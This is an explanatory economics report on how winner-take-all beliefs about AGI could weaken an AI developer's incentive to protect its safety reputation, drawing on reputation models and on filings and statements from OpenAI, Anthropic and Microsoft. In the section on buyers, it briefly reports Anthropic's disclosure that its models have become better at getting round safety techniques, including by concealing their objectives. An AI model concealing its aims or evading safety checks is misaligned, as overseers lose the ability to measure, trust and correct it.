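# Winner-take-all beliefs about AGI and the value of protecting a safety reputation

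## What is a safety reputation, and why would an AI developer protect it?

A safety reputation is what customers, staff, investors and governments believe about how carefully an AI developer works. It matters most for frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the state of the art. A developer that business customers trust can sell more, or charge more, than an equally capable rival they don't trust. The extra profit it earns each year from this trust is its reputational rent.

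Since the early 1980s, economists have had a fairly exact account of when such a rent is large enough to keep a firm honest. The account assumes that the business will continue much as before. A developer might instead hold a winner-take-all belief, which is that the first company to build transformative AI (AI able to do most of the work people do, including research) will capture most of its value and leave little for the others. That developer would have to calculate differently whether its safety reputation is worth protecting.

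### Why buyers go by the maker's record

Before buying access to an AI model, a bank can try it on the bank's own work and check whether the code runs and the summaries are accurate. It cannot easily check which safety tests the developer skipped, how long anyone looked at a worrying result, or how the model will behave in untested situations. The developer can therefore cut corners by saving time or money on safety work in ways that outsiders may discover only later, or never.

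Customers know less about the safety of an AI model than its maker does, so they rely on the maker's record. Buyers had this problem before AI. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, gave safety features as his example of something that buyers find hard to detect even after purchase. With AI, even the maker has only a partial view. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its public share sale in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models' aims match the intended ones "may decline as a result". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's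 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, drew attention to a related warning, that models may come to do autonomous work faster than human reviewers can monitor it.

According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that there were "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to companies, and explained, "Businesses value trust and reliability." On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, Anthropic presents its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to safety. These are a seller's statements about what its customers want. They make it likely that some reputational rent exists but don't show how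 large it is, and those customers are probably paying in good part for reliability in daily use.

A developer's reputation also depends on what other people believe, which the developer does not control. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* that it had signed a public statement disputing Anthropic's safety branding. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

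Different audiences can also draw opposite conclusions from the same conduct. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some buyers may see that refusal as evidence of care. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or decide against buying.

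### Where the theory comes from

The economics of reputation rests on the idea of a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other many times and can reward or punish each other for past conduct. A seller has a strong incentive to pass off a bad product as a good one if the buyer will never return, but less of one if doing so could lose the buyer's business next year.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how much future business a firm must stand to lose for it to keep its promises about quality. Their model excludes other reasons to keep those promises, since no court enforces them and managers care only about wealth. But it strengthens the incentive to be honest by assuming that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying from it anything whose quality they cannot check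 beforehand.

Even this is not enough if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. The honest firm then earns nothing above its costs, so it would lose no profit if all its customers left. It makes more money by selling the bad product once at the good product's price and then leaving the market. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. Nobody makes the good product, although buyers would have paid for it.

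A price above cost solves the problem by giving the honest firm a stream of profit that cheating would end. The firm keeps its promise if that stream is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler described the premium as "protection money" that consumers pay for good behaviour. Buyers who understand the situation distrust a lower price, since a firm charging it would have too little to lose. New firms attracted by the profits therefore can't win these buyers by undercutting the price. Instead, firms compete by spending money on things that become worthless if they lose their good name, such as advertising or an expensive sign. Klein and Leffler called these assets brand name capital and compared them to collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats.

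How much the future stream is worth today depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a firm counts future money as worth less than money now. At 10%, a promise of $110 next year is worth $100 today. Shapiro turned this into a short calculation. Call the price p, the cost of the good product c, the cost of the worst product that a firm can get away with m, and the discount rate r. A firm that keeps up its quality for ever earns p − c in every period, starting now, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. A firm that "milks" its reputation earns p − m once and then leaves the market. The first amount is at least as large as the second when

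p − c ≥ r × (c − m).

The left side is the rent per period, and c − m is what the firm saves by cutting quality. So the firm stays honest if the saving is at most the rent divided by the discount rate. Shapiro (1983) stressed in the published version of the argument, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, that the premium also repays a newcomer's early losses. A newcomer has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers trust it.

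*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) bases reputation on buyers' uncertainty about what kind of firm they face. One long-lived player meets a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays only once but has seen all the earlier play. The long-lived player has a course of action it would most like to commit to, which for a seller of AI might be "always do the safety work". If the opponents assign even a small probability to the player being a type that always acts this way, its payoff in any equilibrium exceeds a certain lower bound. As the player becomes more patient, with r falling towards zero, that bound rises towards the payoff it would get if it could commit.

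Each time buyers expect carelessness and get care, they revise their opinion of the firm, and after a limited number of such surprises they come to expect care. The money spent on care until then matters little to a patient firm, but an impatient one may never think it worth starting. A firm that isn't careful by nature can earn the same reputation by imitating a careful one for long enough.

This result depends on buyers being able to see what the firm did. Levine and Fudenberg noted that it must be modified when the two sides do not move at the same time, because different strategies may then look the same from outside. The same problem arises in AI, where customers cannot tell a developer that skipped a test and had no accident from one that ran the test.

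### The ordinary condition

Real customers do not always find out, and they do not all leave when they do. With an allowance for each of these facts, the condition for a developer to refrain from cutting corners becomes

g ≤ q × l × R / r.

Here g is the one-off saving from cutting the corner, R is the yearly reputational rent, and r is the discount rate. The chance that outsiders find out is q, and l is the share of the rent that the developer loses if they do. R / r is the present value of receiving R every year forever, and multiplying it by q and l gives the developer's expected loss.

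Both allowances have some support in the theory. When Shapiro let buyers sometimes miss the true quality, the premium needed to keep a firm honest rose in inverse proportion to the chance that they noticed, and q enters the formula the same way. Klein and Leffler in effect set l at 1, since every customer leaves in their model. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. Better firms still ended up with more customers, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others. Reputation can therefore work through gradual gains and losses of customers, without all of them leaving at once.

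As an invented example, suppose the rent is $10 billion a year, the discount rate is 10%, the chance of discovery is 50%, and discovery would wipe out 40% of the rent. The whole rent is worth $100 billion today. The expected loss from cutting the corner is 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 billion, or $20 billion, so saving $3 billion would not justify it. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of discovery would have to fall below 7.5% before the saving was worth taking.

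Now let the discount rate be 100%, so that the developer values a dollar next year at fifty cents today. The expected loss drops to $2 billion, and the same $3 billion becomes worth taking, even though the customers, the product and the chance of discovery haven't changed. The developer's decision switches at a discount rate of about 67%. An established company would normally use a far lower rate, but a company that expected its present business to be over within a year or two might act as if its rate were that high.

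### What the condition depends on

The formula treats the rent as permanent, but no firm lasts for ever. Klein and Leffler showed in a footnote that no premium, however high, can keep quality above the minimum if everyone knows the date of the last sale. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers, foreseeing this, pay only for minimum quality. The period before is then effectively the last one, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. But this argument holds only if buyers know the date in advance. If they know only that the firm will end some day, the premium may still deter cheating.

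A developer also needs a rent worth keeping. If price equals cost, R is zero and even certain discovery deters nobody, so falling profit margins matter to safety. Sunk spending can add to what a firm stands to lose. Mills reported that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and owes minimum payments under some of the agreements regardless of demand. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, these commitments work partly as collateral, because Anthropic would still owe those minimums if it lost its customers. The collateral is only partial because a developer could probably pass on some of the capacity to others while computing power is scarce.

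Discovery must also come soon enough to matter to the developer. If the loss of customers in the example began five years later, the expected loss would shrink from $20 billion to about $12 billion at a discount rate of 10%, and from $2 billion to about $60 million at a rate of 100%. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality with a lag.

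Once customers know, AI developers may be unusually easy to punish. Klein and Leffler found that reputation works better the more often buyers come back, and Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, account for a large portion of its revenue, as Ortutay noted, so losing even one would hurt. The main weakness of this deterrent is q, the chance that anyone finds out at all.

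The developer's calculation leaves out harm to its rivals and to the public. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the reputation of the whole industry. A careful developer can therefore lose part of its rent through a rival's carelessness, and that rival does not bear all the damage it causes. Harm to the public could also exceed the developer's own loss. In the example, customers can take away at most the whole $100 billion rent, while Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. A developer can therefore satisfy the condition and still take risks that would be unacceptable to anyone who counted all the harm.

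A prize for being first could weaken even this limited incentive to protect a safety reputation. Skimping on testing would also improve the developer's chance of winning the prize, which might be worth far more than the $3 billion saved. And if the winner's arrival made the old business worthless, the developer could foresee the end of its dealings with customers, who could do it little harm by leaving when they found out.

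## When does the prize for being first outweigh that reputation?

Suppose a developer expects the contest to build transformative AI to end one day with a single winner. We'll call the end of the contest "settlement". Until then, if the developer considers skipping a safety test, it has to weigh the rent from its safety reputation, which it might lose if outsiders find out, against the chance that the time saved might help it win.

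The comparison below is a simple model built for this report. It keeps the rent R, the discount rate r, the chance of discovery q and the share of the rent lost l from the ordinary condition, and adds three quantities:

- h is the chance, in any year, that settlement comes in that year.
- V is the prize, as the winner would value it on the day it wins.
- D is the amount by which cutting corners raises the developer's chance of winning.

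In the model's pure winner-take-all case, one developer receives V at settlement. Every developer, including the winner, then stops earning reputational rent because the old business has become worthless. (In reality some rents might survive settlement, which would strengthen the incentive to be careful.) Cutting corners affects who is likely to win but not when settlement happens.

### Deriving the condition

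Start with the rent. Let A be the value today of $1 a year, paid at the end of each year up to and including the year of settlement. After one year the developer has its first dollar. With probability 1 − h the contest is still open, and the developer again holds an income worth A. Discounting all this by one year gives

A = (1 + (1 − h) × A) / (1 + r),

which simplifies to A = 1 / (r + h). A rent of R a year is therefore worth R / (r + h), where the ordinary condition had R / r. The chance of settlement works like an addition to the discount rate. This is a familiar equivalence in game theory: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, it makes little mathematical difference whether a game may stop after each round or the players simply value later rounds less.

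The prize comes next. A prize of V that arrives with probability h each year has the same expected value as an income of h × V a year until settlement, so to a developer certain of winning it would be worth h × V / (r + h) today. Cutting corners raises the chance of winning by D and so adds D × h × V / (r + h). The expected loss of rent is q × l × R / (r + h). Leaving aside the money saved on the test itself, the developer cuts corners when the gain is larger than the loss. Both have the same denominator, so the condition is

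D × h × V > q × l × R.

The left side is the average yearly prize money that cutting corners adds, and the right side is the average yearly rent that cutting corners loses.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a contest with a similar structure. Developers needed W steps to finish. The fastest earned a small benefit b at each step and a large prize B at the end, and developers tended to copy whichever strategy was earning more. When the prize per step, B/W, was far above b, careless developers took over the population unless carelessness was very likely to cause a disastrous setback. When B/W was far below b, careful developers did better. B/W corresponds to h × V in this report, since a short race and a high yearly chance of settlement both make the prize arrive sooner.

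### Some illustrative numbers

In the earlier example, R was $10 billion a year and q × l was 0.2, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If cutting corners raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points and settlement has a 10% chance each year, the developer breaks even at a prize of $2 billion / (0.02 × 0.1), or $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of settlement is 30%, the break-even prize falls to about $333 billion. The table shows how the break-even prize varies with D and h.

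| Rise in the chance of winning (D) | h = 2% | h = 10% | h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $20 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2 percentage points | $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $333 billion |
| 10 percentage points | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $67 billion |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. D is probably the hardest input to estimate, but a recent model gives some idea of what 2 points might mean. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI developers competing for a commercial prize, where each developer's chance of winning depends on how far ahead of the others it arrives. In the baseline, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. By the same formula, a lead of about five weeks is worth 2 points. A developer could plausibly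 save that much time by shortening its tests. However, Gan set the effect of a head start so that the model would match an assumed racing speed, and the developers in the model gain time by devoting more computing power to research, not by skipping tests.

### Why patience gives no protection

The discount rate affects the value of both the rent and the prize, but it cancels out of the condition. In the ordinary case, a developer that lowers its discount rate from 10% to 1% raises its expected loss from cutting corners from $20 billion to $200 billion, so a patient developer has far more reason to be careful. With a 10% yearly chance of settlement, the same change raises the expected loss only from $10 billion to about $18 billion. The expected gain from a $1 trillion prize also rises from $10 billion to about $18 billion, so the developer's decision stays the same.

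The cancellation is exact only in this stripped-down version. If the developer also pockets a one-off saving g by skipping the test, the condition becomes

g × (r + h) + D × h × V > q × l × R,

and patience helps a little. With a saving of $3 billion and h at 10%, the break-even prize is $700 billion at a discount rate of 10%. It rises towards $850 billion as the rate approaches zero, but it never gets back to $1 trillion.

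A more important qualification is that patience can make a developer less careful, because it raises the value of the prize. V is the prize's value on the day of winning, and most of that would presumably come from profits in later years. Suppose the winner expects $100 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, the prize is worth $1 trillion, exactly the break-even figure. At 5% it is worth $2 trillion and the developer cuts corners, while at 15% it is worth about $667 billion and the developer does the test.

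Economists found this reversal in other kinds of conflict before anyone applied it to AI. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modeled repeated conflict and found that the parties wasted more when they valued the future more. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, explained when to expect this. In their model, two rivals can share a prize in every period or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of the prize, but it also eliminates the loser, which removes the threat of retaliation that normally keeps patient rivals peaceful. The winner keeps everything from then on, so a decisive victory is worth more to rivals who care more about the future.

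McBride and Skaperdas then tested the idea on 72 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair could split the points, which gave both players 20 a round, or either player could force a coin flip. The winner of the flip got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing after that. If the game lasted only one round, flipping was worth 5 points on average, compared with 20 for splitting. If each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, flipping was worth 155 points on average and splitting only 80. Players chose to flip significantly more often when further rounds were possible, and 39 of the 72 did so in both of the longer versions of the game. Playing for a few dollars in a laboratory is very different from running an AI company, but the result suggests that the reasoning comes naturally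 to people.

Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion about patience. In the model, a racing developer would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least 8.3%, in the model's units. Of this, 0.25 points come from the developer's own discounting, 0.5 from the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the discount rate were zero, the required reduction would still be 7.5%. Gan pointed out that the contest's share is large mostly because of the racing speed he assumed, so the exact split matters less than the fact that patience does not reduce the contest's part.

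Patience makes restraint easier when there is no final prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that earn profits until a disaster, if one occurs, ends the business for both. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A lower discount rate makes pacing easier to sustain because both firms want their profits to last. This result differs from McBride and Skaperdas's because here neither firm can secure the future by defeating its rival.

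### The last round

The prospect of a settlement weakens the incentive to be careful because cutting corners brings an extra chance of winning V, the rents from a good reputation may end sooner, and the winner escapes punishment. The shorter rents matter even to a developer with no hope of winning. With a discount rate of 10%, a 10% yearly chance of settlement halves the expected loss from cutting corners, from $20 billion to $10 billion, and a 30% chance reduces it to $5 billion. That would still deter the developer from skipping a test to save $3 billion, so in this example the shorter rents weaken the incentive less than the extra chance of winning V does.

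The condition assumes that customers can take away some of the rent before settlement but none of the winner's prize. This immunity is easy to overlook because it has no separate term. Suppose instead that the winner could lose some of the prize, and that a developer with a 30% chance of winning raises its chance to 32% by cutting corners. If outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out, and the winner would then lose one eighth of the prize, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.125 × 32%, or 2% of V. This cancels the whole gain, so even a modest ability to punish the winner would remove the temptation, however large the prize.

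Shorter rents and immunity are both forms of the last-round problem in repeated games, which Klein and Leffler considered for a known final sale. Their argument that good conduct unravels holds only when the end date is known, but with a constant h the developer always has some chance of needing its customers next year.

But h is unlikely to stay constant, because a developer may raise its estimate sharply as it sees its own models approaching the goal. If h goes from 10% to 90%, the break-even prize in the example falls from $1 trillion to about $111 billion. In theory, expecting carelessness late in the race could also remove the reason to be careful in earlier years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this argument in which both sides know how the chance of continuing will decline, work out when good conduct will stop being worthwhile, and reason backwards from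 there. It also calls the necessary assumptions implausible, since each side would have to calculate the exact date and trust the other to have done the same. In practice, people who play long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the final few rounds. A developer might likewise be careful for years and become careless only when it thought settlement was near, which is also when its models would be most capable.

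Data on eBay sellers are consistent with the last-round problem but don't prove it. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) tracked sellers over time and found that customers punish bad conduct. After a seller's first negative feedback, weekly sales went from growing at 5% to shrinking at 8%. Yet sellers received more negative feedback just before they left the site than they did on average over their lifetime there. Some may have stopped making an effort because they planned to leave. Others may have left because bad feedback had ruined their business, since sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to exit.

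Very rapid progress could leave companies with hardly any earlier interactions in which to build trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, suggested in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if AI advanced fast enough, development might be more like a game that the companies play only once.

### Belief drives conduct

V, D and h all concern the future, so a developer can only act on its estimates of them. Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion but the developer believes it is worth $2 trillion. With h at 10% and D at 2 points, it expects cutting corners to bring in an average of $4 billion a year for a loss of $2 billion. The actual gain is $400 million a year. The developer loses more than it gains, and the public faces the same careless conduct as if the belief had been true.

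A developer gets no feedback on its estimate of the prize until it is too late to use, because settlement happens at most once. With ordinary customers, it can soon see a misjudgment in its sales figures and correct it. Years without a settlement might lead it to lower its estimate of h, but would reveal little about how much a winner could keep. Outside evidence could still change its mind. Askell and colleagues defined the gains from cooperating or defecting relative to each company's beliefs, and observed that correcting mistaken beliefs can resolve a conflict they cause.

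Beliefs about rivals also matter. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that would each prefer to stop developing a dangerous technology if the other stopped too. Each suspects the other may be a reckless type that never stops, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the suspicion is strong enough, neither stops and disaster is certain, even when both are rational.

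If customers don't expect a settlement, they may keep paying a premium for care that the developer no longer has enough reason to take. If they do expect one and understand the developer's position, they should refuse to pay the premium, which would lower R and leave the developer with even less to lose.

### What an infinite prize would mean

A developer might believe that transformative AI will decide the whole future of the economy, or of humanity, and conclude that the prize is infinitely valuable. If V is infinite, the left side of the condition exceeds the right whenever D and h are above zero. A rent of $10 billion a year would then deter the developer no better than a rent of $10, so no reputation would work as a safeguard.

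However, the calculation fails if the prize is literally infinite. A 30% chance and a 32% chance of winning it both have infinite expected value, so the developer can no longer say that cutting corners makes it better off. Game theorists face a similar problem in games that never end, where the total payoff is often infinite whatever the players do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can often avoid this problem by comparing the average payoff per round.

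A very large but finite prize avoids the difficulty and is closer to anything a company could own. Suppose V is $100 trillion, with h at 10% and the usual rent. Cutting corners then pays if it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. If the rent were ten times as large, the threshold would still be only 0.2 points. With a prize this large, the size of the reputation hardly affects the decision, which depends mainly on whether D is positive. If cutting corners leaves the chance of winning unchanged or lowers it, no prize is large enough to justify it.

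The value of the prize also depends on how much of it the winner can keep. Profits of $1 trillion a year forever are worth $10 trillion at a discount rate of 10%. If a fast follower, a developer that soon matches the leader's results, ends those profits after two years, they are worth about $1.7 trillion. With h at 10% and D at half a point, only the larger sum would justify cutting corners. A government might also take part of the profits, and a catastrophe could destroy them.

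D is just as uncertain. Skipping tests saves time, but it can also cause a failure that takes the developer out of the race. Suppose the saved time raises a developer's chance of winning from 30% to 33%, but carelessness brings a 10% risk of such a failure. Its overall chance is then 0.9 × 33%, or 29.7%, so D is slightly negative. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, careless developers worked 50% faster than careful ones. Even in a short race for a huge prize, careful conduct prevailed once the risk of a ruinous setback exceeded about 78%. At risks between 33% and 78%, the developers would have done better if all had been careful, but carelessness spread anyway. D would also be smaller, or negative, if a good safety reputation helped a developer win.

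Rivals can cancel the advantage of cutting safety by doing the same. In Gan's model only differences in arrival dates matter, so if every developer arrives a month earlier, nobody's chance of winning changes. The developers together can therefore bear the full loss of safety and gain nothing in the contest. The temptation to cut safety still remains for a developer that expects its rivals to stay careful, or for one that fears falling behind if they don't.

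AI development could also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, as Askell and colleagues noted. They added that companies entering a market later sometimes do better than the first. If the race never ends, h is zero and the ordinary condition applies again, with the full R / r at stake. The developer might still profit from being ahead for a while, but that temporary profit would count towards g, along with the one-off savings, and customers could still punish the developer afterwards.

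## Do developers believe the first to arrive will take most of the value?

No frontier developer has published its own estimate of what arriving first would be worth, but the companies' statements to investors, agreements with partners and regulatory filings since 2019 give a rough idea of what they expect. In 2019, OpenAI's leaders thought that one company might end up with almost all the value. More recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic better fit a milder belief that several leaders will share most of the value and that a company that falls behind them may lose its business.

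Contracts, company structures and securities filings are more trustworthy evidence of what developers believe than interviews and investor pitches. An executive risks little by making a grand remark in an interview, and a pitch is supposed to impress investors. But somebody usually gives up money or power by agreeing to a contract or company structure, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face lawsuits.

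### What "winning" might mean

Executives who talk about winning the AI race may have in mind a single winner, a small group of leaders, or a contest between countries. Each of these beliefs affects the incentive to be careful differently.

Only the belief in a single winner matches the pure case in the model above. Suppose instead that three developers survive settlement with businesses worth $1 trillion each, and everyone else gets nothing. The same condition applies, but V is now the value of one surviving business, and D is the rise in a developer's chance of being among the three. Take the usual expected loss of $2 billion a year and a 10% yearly chance of settlement. A developer fighting for third place might gain 5 percentage points by cutting corners, which would pay if a surviving business were worth more than $400 billion. A developer far ahead of fourth place might gain only 0.1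 points, which would pay only if the business were worth more than $20 trillion. The temptation is therefore strongest for developers near the edge of the leading group. Survivors would also still have customers, who could punish them for what they did before settlement.

The belief that a rival country must not win has little to do with profit, so falling margins would not weaken it. It gives a developer a reason to outrun only foreign rivals, not other companies in its own country. Both leading American developers have expressed something like it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that he wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI". Anthropic told investors, according to Nolan, that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states and that it was committed to working with free societies to prevent this.

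A developer can feel the same way about a rival company. Fortune reported that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products. If a developer expects that a careless rival would cause a disaster by winning, preventing that disaster is part of its prize. V can then be enormous even if the winner makes little money. A developer that sincerely cares about safety may be especially open to this reasoning.

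### What executives have said

Altman made the most famous statement of the winner-take-all belief in May 2019, in an on-stage interview in San Francisco with Connie Loizos of the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI had recently limited how much its investors could earn. Altman defended the limit by saying that if the company succeeded, it could maybe capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have that. (In physics, the future light cone is everything that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach.) He had a reason to make the prize sound large, because he was explaining why the limit was needed, and he did say "maybe". But the remark shows that he took the possibility of a single winner seriously.

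Altman sounded different six years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). The analyst Ben Thompson asked him whether a site with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be worth more in five years, and Altman thought it would be the site. His answer suggests he didn't expect the best model to take all the value within those five years.

Other executives have compared the industry with cloud computing, where a few large companies have competed for years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that corporate buyers would insist on several suppliers and that open-source models would also keep any one company from taking everything. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that he expected three or perhaps four main AI companies, as in cloud computing, because competing costs so much.

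These remarks required no more sacrifice than Altman's did in 2019. Microsoft sells access to models from several developers, so it benefits if no single developer dominates. A chief executive who openly hoped for a monopoly would also attract attention from competition authorities.

Some boasts are about competition with startups rather than with other AI developers. On the podcast 20VC in 2024, Altman warned many startups that "we're going to steamroll you". He meant companies that build small products on today's models and assume the models won't improve. OpenAI could put all of these companies out of business and still have strong rivals.

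### What Anthropic told early investors

Anthropic made a more specific prediction in a 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained and reported on that April. Anthropic wrote that its future models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural, so it was predicting that a leading group, presumably including Anthropic, would pull ahead, not that a single developer would win. It also said when it would become too late for others to catch up, which Altman's remark did not.

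Anthropic had a strong motive to predict that latecomers would never catch up, because investors who believe this have a reason to invest now and accept a high price. Still, exaggerating in a pitch is riskier than exaggerating in a remark, because the company has to face the same investors again when it next needs money. Anthropic's leaders probably thought the prediction was likely to come true, but stated it with more confidence than they felt.

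### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI adopted a structure that reflected its uncertainty about how much AGI would be worth. It set up a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the later caps with investors, and in 2021 Altman apparently said the cap was by then a single-digit multiple.

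The cap is better evidence than the light-cone remark because investors normally pay less for a share with a limited upside. OpenAI had little reason to accept a lower price unless its leaders thought that returns could pass 100 times. But they could have thought so without expecting OpenAI to take most of the value from AGI. The earliest backers of a successful technology company sometimes earn a hundredfold return in an ordinary competitive market. And a founder who thinks a vast prize is possible but unlikely can promise most of it away and expect to lose little.

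Altman wrote in his May 2025 letter announcing the cap's removal that it had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would give everyone ordinary shares instead. This is the most direct evidence that a developer once designed its structure around a possible single winner and later thought that outcome less likely.

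OpenAI also had a financial reason to say so. Altman wrote in the same letter that making its services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that the investment company SoftBank had made a $30 billion investment conditional on the conversion and could otherwise have cut it to $20 billion. With that much money depending on the change, OpenAI would have wanted a respectable argument for it whether or not its leaders had changed their minds.

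The argument Altman chose is also a little odd. If many companies share the market, huge returns become less likely, and a cap on them costs investors less. Investors probably still wanted the cap removed because the later caps were much lower than 100 times the investment. An investor limited to, say, six times its money could reach that limit through ordinary success in a crowded market, so pressure from investors to remove the cap doesn't show that they expected a single winner.

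Before OpenAI removed its profit caps, any profits beyond them belonged to the nonprofit. Now investors and staff share in those profits without limit, alongside the nonprofit, which kept control and a large shareholding. Altman announced this change in the same letter in which he played down the chance of one dominant company, but the change gave OpenAI's investors and staff more to gain if OpenAI became one.

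The removal also makes the original cap weaker evidence. OpenAI dropped it after six years, when there was no sign that it would soon come due, and a company gives up little by promising to limit distant profits if it can withdraw the promise before they arrive. Some of the newer promises may be firmer. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found that the final version answered many of its objections, though far from all. It noted that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had required most of the improvements, so OpenAI can't weaken those without risking legal action.

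### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For almost seven years, a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave the arrival of AGI legal consequences. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause from the July 2019 announcement that OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to this report's definition of transformative AI.

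That definition is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars, and the companies later adopted a financial test. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, which totaled about $100 billion. Microsoft earned roughly that much in its 2025 financial year while facing many competitors, so a developer could pass this test without beating its rivals.

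In October 2025 the companies revised the terms again. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel did so, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

The AGI clause disappeared in April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause had been removed, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the same.

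The original clause suggests that OpenAI expected its technology after AGI to be too valuable, or too dangerous, to leave in a commercial partner's hands. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI expected to be the only developer with AGI, because it divided the value of OpenAI's technology between two partners and would have worked the same way if five rivals had built AGI in the same month. Microsoft's acceptance of the clause is also ambiguous, since its executives may have thought AGI was far off, or the earlier technology may have been worth the price by itself.

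OpenAI's decision to give up the clause is modest evidence that its leaders no longer expected AGI to suddenly change the business. If they had been confident of reaching AGI well before 2030 and of proving it to a panel, a right to change the terms at that point would have been worth a lot to them. But in return they got a limit on the payments and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider, and they avoided a likely court fight over the meaning of AGI.

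### What Anthropic told investors under legal liability

A false statement would cost Anthropic more in its October 2026 prospectus than in any other document. But investors can sue over a serious danger that the company left out and are unlikely to sue over a listed danger that never came, so companies list almost everything. Nolan counted about 94 pages on risks in the roughly 300-page filing, so including a risk doesn't show that Anthropic thinks it likely.

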